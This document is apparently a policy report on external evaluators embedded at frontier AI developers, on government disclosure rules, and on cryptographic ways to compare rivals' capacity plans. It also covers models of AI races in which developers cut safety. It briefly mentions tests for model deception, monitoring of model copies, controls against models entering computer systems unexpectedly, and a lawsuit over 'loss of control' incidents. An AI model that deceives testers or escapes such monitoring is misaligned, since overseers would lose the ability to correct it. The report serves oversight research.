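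Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if it finds that one of OpenAI's deception tests fails on an unreleased model, the agreement bars it from publishing that result. If Anthropic uses a similar test, it may not learn of the problem unless OpenAI passes it on through the Frontier Model Forum. Delaying publication can have the same effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but other developers with the same flaw would stay exposed until publication.

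Critics have focused on Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

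Apollo has become more critical of the pilot. In November, it called the pilot an ambitious first step. By 4 December, its head of research was saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that is right, Apollo may be unable to answer its main question even for OpenAI.

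For a joint review, the choice of tasks is a bigger obstacle than the missing Slack account. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The four tasks also don't involve chip orders, power contracts or release dates. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. That study would bring an outsider closer to the plans of only one developer, OpenAI.

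### What other developers have arranged

Anthropic has gone further with METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

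Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level of access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has discussed a role for Hugging Face.

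Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. METR may therefore see some of Anthropic's plans for compute, but probably not all of them, because a risk assessment team has little reason to read an electricity contract.

An embedded evaluator could also confirm that a company is keeping to its schedule. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027. METR's staff could probably check whether the run had started and publish a yes or no, without revealing its size or expected end date. Rivals deciding whether to delay their own runs would find that more convincing than Anthropic's word.

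Much less is public about the other developers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and work with other third parties. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google is using the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Testing a model is a much narrower job than working inside the company that trains it. Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have named any embedded evaluators by early December.

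### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least two developers' safety plans rely on the same organisation. METR also tests public models from several companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven contributors from METR, some of whom may also work on the embedded assessments.

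The published numbers of evaluators are small. Anthropic has six from METR, and OpenAI has six from Apollo plus unstated numbers from the other three. As an illustration, if each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a team of six, they would need 36 people, three times the total in the two teams whose size is known. Nobody has published the companies' actual combined demand.

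Rules against leaks increase the number of evaluators needed. One proposed rule would bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time, and OpenAI's terms also include a cooling-off period. Suppose every assignment lasts four months and an evaluator must then wait six months before starting at a rival. Evaluators who changed company after each assignment would work only 40 percent of the time, so filling 36 places would take 90 people. The same rules make comparison harder, because no evaluator could see inside two companies at once. METR could still compare two companies by having a separate small team read agreed summaries from both, but it would need each developer's consent.

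Six people may be too few to evaluate even one company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and were sometimes overconfident.

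Experienced evaluators seem scarcer than the money to pay them. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. At $500,000 per evaluator per year, that would pay for 800 people. But new recruits need to learn how frontier models are trained, and most people who already know work for the developers. Heavy funding from a developer also weakens an evaluator's independence. thezvi notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned it down.

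Relying on one outside firm can also spread its mistakes to several developers. ITPro reports that "misconfigurations" involving the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone reading the three companies' testing plans together could have seen that they all depended on Irregular and asked who checked its work. The oil companies had a similar problem in 2010, when a single contractor wrote all five spill plans. Hiring more evaluators would help only if developers didn't all choose the same ones.

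### The White House accord

The six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

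CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and settled some dates. By 31 December 2026, when the external auditors are due, each company is also to announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for its board committee's compliance review.

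A board committee reads only about its own company. CNA's account doesn't identify anyone who will receive all six auditors' reports or mention a duty to publish them. The task force already meets all the companies and could ask for the reports, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could decline.

The auditors may not use a common standard either. A company that hires two people for a week and one that admits a team for a year can both announce that they have hired an external auditor. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale that would show the difference. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes its four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest covers audits of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. Requiring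 each auditor to state its level would let the task force see which audits it could compare, without revealing anything about a developer's plans.

### What developers give to governments

Governments can require developers to provide documents that outside evaluators have to negotiate for. The table lists the main arrangements in Europe and the United States, all of which cover safety more than capacity.

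| Arrangement | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Secrecy | Comparing or publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation for each model, including its training compute and energy use | The European Commission's AI Office | On request | Officials must protect trade secrets | The office can request information and evaluate models; the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk |
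| EU code of practice | The full safety framework, and a safety report on each model | AI Office | Framework within five working days of adoption; report by release, or slightly later in some cases | Same as the Act; companies publish summaries where necessary | No specific duty to publish totals |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company; incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Exempt from public-records requests | Yearly report with anonymised totals of incidents, from 2027 |
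| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incident reports; developers also publish their frameworks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish | The office will issue yearly reports |
| US testing agreements | Access to models, often before release | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Agreed with each company | Agreed with each company | The centre can compare its own results but has no duty to |

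The European arrangements come closest to a joint review of safety plans. Developers that sign the code give the AI Office their frameworks without the redactions in the public versions, so its staff can compare them in full. Each developer must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The code allows developers to draw on joint forecasts with other providers for these estimates. If five developers gave dates between March and December 2027, the office could publish the range without naming anyone, and evaluators and governments could prepare for such a model as early as March.

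OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, so the AI Office can demand documents from it, but Meta can choose another way to show that it complies. Because evaluators are in short supply, the code also lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones.

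California receives the best regular information about unreleased models. Developers' quarterly summaries could show the Office of Emergency Services that several companies were using similar models internally and relying on similar safeguards. However, the law requires a public total only for incidents, and a summary may omit details needed to compare companies. California can also obtain documents through lawsuits. ITPro reports that in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. A lawsuit can reveal far more than a summary, but usually after the damage and about one company at a time.

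US testing agreements are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign with the American centre and its British counterpart. Government testers see models from several competitors, so they can notice weaknesses the models share, but they depend on each company for time and access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, which left the public with only OpenAI's assurance that they worked.

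Testing a model also reveals little about how the company handles it. Apollo points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. One example is whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. A government that received only the model would not learn about these procedures.

Capacity plans are almost entirely missing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold, which can reveal a large training run before it ends. The Act's technical documentation records how much compute and energy a model used. Neither the notice nor the documentation shows how many chips the company expects next year or which power station it plans to rely on. European operators of large data centres also report their energy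 use each year, and the EU publishes the figures in aggregate, but the reports cover existing sites and often come from a landlord instead of the AI developer. Grid regulators receive plans for electricity, but not the safety plans that depend on it.

Congress may add to the American requirements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. The disclosure requirement would show the federal government one of the most sensitive parts of a developer's plans, but not its supplies of chips and power.

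### How bank regulators read competing banks' plans

American bank regulators have been doing something close to a joint review for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the largest banks to file resolution plans, usually called living wills, with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. One part of each plan is public and the rest is confidential, so competitors don't see the sensitive material.

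In August 2014 the two agencies reported common faults in the plans of eleven large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, clearing houses and regulators would behave during a failure. They had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes that an orderly bankruptcy would require.

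The assumption about trading partners shows why it helped to read the plans together. Derivatives contracts often let the other side end the contract when a bank fails. If thousands of partners do so at once, the bank may have to sell assets at very low prices, which hurts other banks that own similar assets. One bank could hardly solve this alone, because its partners had to agree to new terms, and many of them were other large banks. In November 2014, eighteen major banks adopted a standard contract change that delays such terminations. They did so without reading one another's confidential plans, although regulators had to push them.

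The next round produced individual findings. In April 2016 the agencies announced their decisions on the plans that eight American banks had filed the year before:

| Bank | Federal Reserve | FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Not credible | Not credible |
| Goldman Sachs | No such finding | Not credible |
| Morgan Stanley | Not credible | No such finding |
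| Citigroup | No such finding | No such finding |

The law gives the agencies power to act only when both reach the same conclusion, so five banks had to correct their plans by October. Four did, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it corrected the rest. The published decision letters described what was wrong with each plan but left out the confidential figures, so they did not expose the banks' secrets.

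One weakness of the precedent is that only a bank failure really tests a living will. Credit Suisse came close to failing in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of winding it up under a resolution plan. The sale prevented a collapse but gave little evidence of whether the plan would have worked. AI plans would be somewhat easier to test, since a reviewer can run an exercise in a developer's sandbox or ask a power company whether it has promised the same electricity twice.

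Bank regulators have powers that nobody has over American AI developers' plans. Every large bank must file a plan, so a careless bank can't opt out. The agencies tell banks which economic conditions to assume, which makes the plans comparable. They can reject a plan, make the rejection public and limit the bank's growth until the plan improves. If the plan still falls short after two years of these limits, they can order the bank to sell parts of its business. They also have permanent staff inside the largest banks who can check whether the plan matches what the bank does.

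The EU's AI Office can demand documents and ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But these powers apply only to models and to duties under the AI Act, so the office can't require a capacity plan or reject one because it relies on chips that a rival has also reserved.

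Developers could use contracts to reproduce part of the system used for banks. They would agree to give one outside evaluator their plans on the same date, answer the same questions and let it publish the faults that several plans share. The evaluator could not compel a company to take part or penalise one that ignored its findings. It would also need enough staff to read several companies' plans, and no evaluator has yet shown that it can spare them.

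## Comparing plans without disclosing them

An evaluator that reads several developers' full plans could leak them. Developers can reduce that risk by restricting who reads the plans, restricting what the reader may publish, or using a computation in which nobody reads the plans. The table lists these methods from most to least trust required.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who could cheat | Main cost |
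|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean team | Complete plans, including prose | A report that lawyers have checked | A team member who leaks, or who later joins a rival | Experts' time and limits on their other work |
| Intermediary that publishes totals | Figures on an agreed form | Totals, or a warning about a conflict | The intermediary's staff, or a thief who breaks into its records | Secure storage and staff to check the figures |
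| Secure multiparty computation | Figures split into random shares | Only the agreed result | Server operators who pool their shares | Special software and several independent operators |

A developer can submit false figures under any of these methods. A clean team is the most likely to notice because it reads the documents behind the figures.

### Clean teams

Companies negotiating a merger often use a clean team, a small group that may read both sides' secrets but takes no part in commercial decisions. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission advise companies to exclude anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy from the team and to have outside lawyers vet its members. If managers need a report, the team should combine the figures and remove the names, and a lawyer should check the result. When the work ends, members should destroy both the documents and their own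 analyses. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* notes that EU guidelines now accept clean teams outside mergers too.

Of the three methods, only a clean team handles prose well. It can read each company's internal procedures and notice, for example, that two companies use "before deployment" differently. A form would reveal this only if it included a question about the term.

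A clean team would be harder to maintain in AI than in a merger. A merger ends, but a joint review would probably happen every year, and an expert who has read five training schedules can't forget them. Removing names also hides little when there are only five developers. A one-year paid cooling-off period for eight experts, at $500,000 each, would add $4 million to the cost.

### Intermediaries that publish only totals

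The European Commission describes a trustee that signs confidentiality agreements with several companies, then collects, checks and combines their data so that nobody can attribute a figure to one company. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, participants should in principle see only their own data and the final totals.

Reporting only totals protects companies much better when there are hundreds of them than when there are five. The usual remedy is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but this can remove a lot of the useful results. Bogdanov (2015) describes an Estonian study that linked students' records to tax records. Dropping every group of fewer than three people would have excluded 54 percent of master's students and 78 percent of PhD students.

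If an intermediary could publish only totals that included all five developers, it could report their planned gigawatts for the whole country, but not that two of them were relying on the same substation. The developers would have to let it warn those two companies privately about such an overlap, which is one of the most useful things a joint review could find.

### A secure sum worked by hand

With secure multiparty computation, nobody has to read the plans. Suppose developers A, B and C plan to use 3, 5 and 4 gigawatts from a shared supply of 10. Each splits its figure into three shares and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock does at 12, so 118 becomes 18. A picks its first two shares, 41 and 77, at random. Its last share must then be 85, because 41 + 77 + 85 = 203, which wraps round to 3, A's planned figure.

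| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 41 | 77 | 85 | 3 |
| B's shares | 62 | 19 | 24 | 5 |
| C's shares | 8 | 53 | 43 | 4 |
| Sum of each column | 11 | 49 | 52 | 12 |

Each server publishes only the sum of its column. Those sums add up to 112, which wraps round to 12, so the plans total 12 gigawatts, 2 more than the supply. Nobody has seen another developer's plan. Even if the operators of servers 1 and 2 compared A's shares, they would learn nothing about A's plan, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99, and each number would give a different plan. If all three operators combined their shares, they could reconstruct every plan.

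One dishonest operator can still falsify the total. If server 1 published 14 instead of 11, the total would become 15 and nobody could tell. Some protocols include checks that detect this, but these checks require more computing.

Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, explains that servers can add secret numbers quickly because each server works alone. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages, so network delays often determine the speed. These delays hardly matter for small problems. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, reports that 1,229 bidders traded Danish sugar beet contracts in 2008 through a secure computation that took about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting shares. The sugar company, the growers' association and the technology provider each ran one part of the computation,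 which was sensible because the buyer and the sellers had little reason to conspire.

An Estonian association of technology companies was less careful in 2011, when it used the method to compare members' profits, labour costs and other figures. Three companies hosted the servers, but one person administered them all and could have reconstructed every figure. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2011) concluded from user feedback that the technique gave sufficient assurance. But after two rounds, the association's board decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. AI developers have more to keep secret, but they too might prefer a simpler method if they found an intermediary they trusted.

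### What the answer gives away

Cryptography cannot hide what developers can infer from the answer. As in the earlier example of the 30 evaluators, each developer can subtract its own figure from the total. A learns that B and C together plan 9 gigawatts, B learns that A and C plan 7, and C learns that A and B plan 8. If satellite photographs suggest that B is building 5, A can work out C's figure too. With only two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure.

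Publishing only "fits" or "does not fit" reveals less than publishing the total. Suppose A knows only that B and C each plan a whole number of gigawatts from 0 to 10, which allows 121 combinations. If A learns that the total is 12 gigawatts, 10 combinations remain possible. If A learns only that the plans do not fit, it can infer that B and C plan at least 8 gigawatts between them, which leaves 85 combinations. A yes-or-no answer is also less useful, because nobody learns whether the shortfall is 1 gigawatt or 10.

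Repeated queries undo this protection. A entered 3 and got "does not fit". If it now enters 1, the answer is "fits", so B and C together plan at most 9. If it then enters 2, the answer is "does not fit", so they plan at least 9. After three queries, A knows that they plan exactly 9, which it could also have calculated from the total. Testing the same plans against a supply of 11 and then 12 would reveal just as much.

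The developers could prevent this by fixing the supply figure in advance and allowing each company one entry per quarter. If they published totals instead, some information would still leak over time. For example, if everyone knows that only B has changed its plans since the last quarter, they can work out the size of B's change by comparing the two totals.

### Finding the same entry on two lists

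Private set intersection finds the entries that two secret lists have in common without revealing the rest. It can therefore show that two developers are counting on the same substation, which a sum can't show.

It isn't enough for each developer to scramble its list with a public formula, because a rival could scramble the name of every substation in Texas and look for matches. In one common design, each developer also uses a secret number. Suppose the public formula turns a substation's name into 4, A's secret number is 3 and B's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

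- A raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, or a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to B, which raises it to the power of 5 and gets a remainder of 3.
- B raises 4 to the power of 5, which gives 1,024, or a remainder of 12. It sends 12 to A, which raises it to the power of 3 and also gets a remainder of 3.

The two results match because the order of the powers makes no difference. A substation whose name becomes 9 would end up as 6, so it would not match. Real systems use far larger numbers to prevent B from working backwards, as it could here from 18 to 4.

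If developer A listed 12 sites and developer B listed 9, they might find that they shared two and learn nothing about the other 17 except how many there were. But B could cheat by listing every substation in Texas, which would reveal all of A's sites there. The developers could limit the length of the lists, or accept only sites for which a utility had confirmed an application.

Two developers could also compare lists of research projects, including abandoned ones, and discover that both had given up on the same method. This would work only if they used the same names, since "pathogen uplift test" and "biological misuse evaluation" would not match. They could agree on a code for each topic, but broad codes would match projects with little in common, and narrow ones would miss real overlaps.

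### Putting plans into a common format

Figures can be as ambiguous as names. Suppose A and C count all the electricity they take from the grid, while B's 5 gigawatts covers only its computing equipment. If cooling and power conversion add 20 percent, B needs 6 gigawatts, and the three need 13 gigawatts in total, not 12. A clean team could notice this in B's documents, but the operator of a server that holds only random shares could not. Before computing a secure sum, the developers would have to agree on what to report, for example megawatts of grid electricity at a named connection point in each quarter.

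Safety plans are harder to put on a form than capacity plans. A form can include a field for how many weeks of testing follow the end of training, but an employee has to work out that number from pages of prose and may choose an interpretation that favors the developer.

A secure enclave might avoid this step. This protected part of a computer runs only agreed code and hides its contents even from the computer's owner. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the organisation OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a secret set of biology questions from the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) into one enclave. Anthropic didn't see the questions, and the institute didn't see the model's weights. The enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the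 evaluation took less than two hours.

Developers could in principle put several prose plans into an enclave with a language model and release only the conflicts it found. They would have to trust the enclave's hardware and the model's reading of the plans, and the trial did not test either with plans.

### How satellite operators check one another's plans

Rival satellite operators already check their confidential plans for conflicts. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and left more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Operators can avoid collisions if they know where other satellites will be, but detailed trajectories can reveal commercial or military secrets.

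In the same year, operators formed the Space Data Association, a non-profit that acts as a trusted intermediary. *Spacecraft Safety Made Stronger* (Oltrogge, Hall and colleagues, 2023) explains that each member must give the association's data centre the predicted positions of its satellites for the next seven days, including planned manoeuvres. The centre converts the data to a common format, looks for close approaches, warns the operators concerned and tells them whom to call. Legal agreements restrict what anyone may do with the data. The participants in 2023 included Intelsat, SES and Eutelsat, which competed for customers.

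Hall (2024), in *SDC Data Sharing*, counted 32 operators and 693 spacecraft in the scheme, a small share of those in orbit. The Space Data Association's *Who are the SDA* (2026) promises that an alert discloses only the minimum data necessary for safety. However, the Space Data Association's *2024 June SDA Workshop Summary of Key Messages* (2024) acknowledges that some operators don't want to share confidential data.

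Cryptographers have built versions without a central reader. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that lets two operators compute the chance of a collision without showing each other their orbits. The computation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. If each pair took three minutes, checking all 693 spacecraft against one another would take one laptop about 500 days, although a real system would rule out most pairs first. Five AI developers make only ten pairs, so computing time would hardly matter.

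ShareSat, which the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing with the European Space Agency, splits the orbital data among three servers run by separate operators. The only outputs are the names of the two objects, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach.

The results can be accurate despite the secrecy. Operators record a satellite's position at intervals, so the software has to estimate where it is in between. Varkel tested this step on real trajectories. Estimating from two neighbouring positions gave an average error of about 15 kilometres, and using six reduced it to 3 centimetres, well within the target of 1 metre. But each extra position requires more of the slow secure multiplications.

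*Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) traces ShareSat to a prototype published in 2015. Yet in October 2025, Cybernetica had validated the system only in a laboratory and was still looking for a collision-avoidance service to adopt it (Cybernetica, 2025). The trusted intermediary had been issuing warnings since 2010. AI developers would probably do well to start with an intermediary too, and use secure computation only for the few figures they would never show it.

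### Making the inputs true

Cryptography hides a developer's figure but doesn't ensure that it is true. If A enters 1 gigawatt instead of 3, the total is 10 and the plans appear to fit. If it enters 9, the total is 18, and B and C may cut back unnecessarily. Checks for dishonest servers don't help, because the servers process the false figure correctly. Satellite operators can't lie as easily, because the data centre that receives their predictions compares them with independent tracking. That kind of check isn't possible for an AI developer's planned data centre, because there is nothing to track until it is built.

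One remedy is an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. An auditor with similar access could check A's figure against its power contracts. This reintroduces a human reader, but each developer could use a different auditor so that no one person sees all the plans.

Checking signed records would require less access. If a utility digitally signed each connection agreement, A could use a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, to show that its figure equalled the total of its signed agreements. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how the prover locks the data into a short fingerprint, called a commitment, and then proves that the hidden values satisfy a set of equations.

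Such proofs are still slow for AI training. One system takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per training example for models with up to 11.2 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Adding up a dozen contracts requires far less computation.

Signed records would stop A from inflating its figure but not from leaving out a contract. A second secure sum could reveal the omission. If the utilities enter the capacity they have promised to all the developers and the total is 12 gigawatts, while the developers' own figures add up to 10, then one or more developers have left out 2 gigawatts. This works only if the utilities' records name the developer that will use the power, and many name only a landlord.

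Penalties can make lying unprofitable. If a false figure would earn a developer $20 million and an audit has a 10 percent chance of catching it, the penalty has to be more than $200 million. It should apply to false statements about existing contracts and not to honest changes of plan, or developers would avoid updating their figures.

### Proposals for AI developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers need a third party, either a government or a private body, to pass safety information between them, because direct exchange could break antitrust law. The more technical proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with how chips have been used rather than with companies' plans.

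*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer provides a receipt for every job its chips have run. The receipts keep the details private but must add up to the data centre's full capacity. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the receipts cover only 80, the missing 20 could have gone to an undeclared training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a version that uses analog sensors attached to the chips.

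*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. It leaves undeclared clusters to other methods, which is a large gap because a developer could cheat by using undisclosed chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys such schemes, including one that tracks compute without counting it twice. In another, a training run can start only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. That would give rivals or governments a veto, which is much more than a joint review needs. The survey finds that developers could soon build on security features already in commercial chips, but protection against a state with physical access to the hardware needs more research.

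None of these proposals adds up developers' future capacity. Compute accounting could later help a joint review by showing whether a developer that declared 3 gigawatts really used about that much. Developers could try a secure sum of planned gigawatts before any of this hardware is ready, because it needs no special chips.

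## Whether knowing rivals' plans makes competition safer

A joint review reveals little about rivals, but even that could calm a developer that wrongly believes it is behind. A developer could also learn that it is only weeks behind and might win by skipping some tests. Researchers who model such races mathematically reach different conclusions about whether this information makes them safer, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and whether rivals can respond to each other.

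### A race in which knowledge adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

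A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half of it. The first team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If both capabilities are public, the second team will take almost any risk to win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The first team can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 percent. But if the second team's capability were 0.5, the first could choose complete safety and still win, so making capabilities public would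 reduce the risk from 25 percent to zero.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams could have gives the overall risk of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When µ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)² ÷ 3µ² if each team knows only its own capability, and e(3µ − e) ÷ 3µ² if each team knows both capabilities. As µ grows, the risk falls faster when capabilities are private, because the race is then dangerous only if both teams are weak, rather than whenever they are close in capability.

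Ignorance of everyone's capability is the safest condition in every row, but developers that test their own models every day can't be ignorant of their own capability. For a joint review, the last two columns matter. Public knowledge is less safe in three of the four rows and safer in the last, where enmity is moderate and skipping precautions matters more than skill.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the smallest lead guarantees victory, the losers can't cause a disaster, and the teams can't make agreements. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models, so a developer can do damage without winning a race.

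### How much a small lead is worth

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first assumption. In the paper's model, a lead improves a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much the lead helps. A team with a lead of 0.1 (after subtracting safety) wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6 and 99 percent if it is 50.

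They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners, so the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the danger of discovering a small one.

It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer that finishes two months late can still sell its model, decisiveness is low and publishing capabilities should be fairly safe. If the first developer to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else, decisiveness is high, and a gap of a few months is the kind that makes public knowledge dangerous.

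Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety affects the outcome. Each side then invests less in safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If nobody knows either side's capability, enmity is 1 and both sides' safety counts equally, each side can choose half the safety level it would have chosen if the loser's safety had no effect.

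The historical examples fit the model but are illustrations, not tests. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched one four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, which suggests that telling a developer it is behind could be harmful. However, only the player who took a risk in the game bore it, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival.

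### Seeing a rival speed up or stop

In those two models, the teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a fixed rate, slower than a company's top speed. If the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid the risk by pacing, or advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

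A company might cheat by speeding up in secret, because its rival sees new capabilities only when the company deploys them. If safety knowledge improves at half of top speed and deployment takes six months, the cheating company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

The table applies their formulas to invented figures. Developing at top speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent. The companies discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge.

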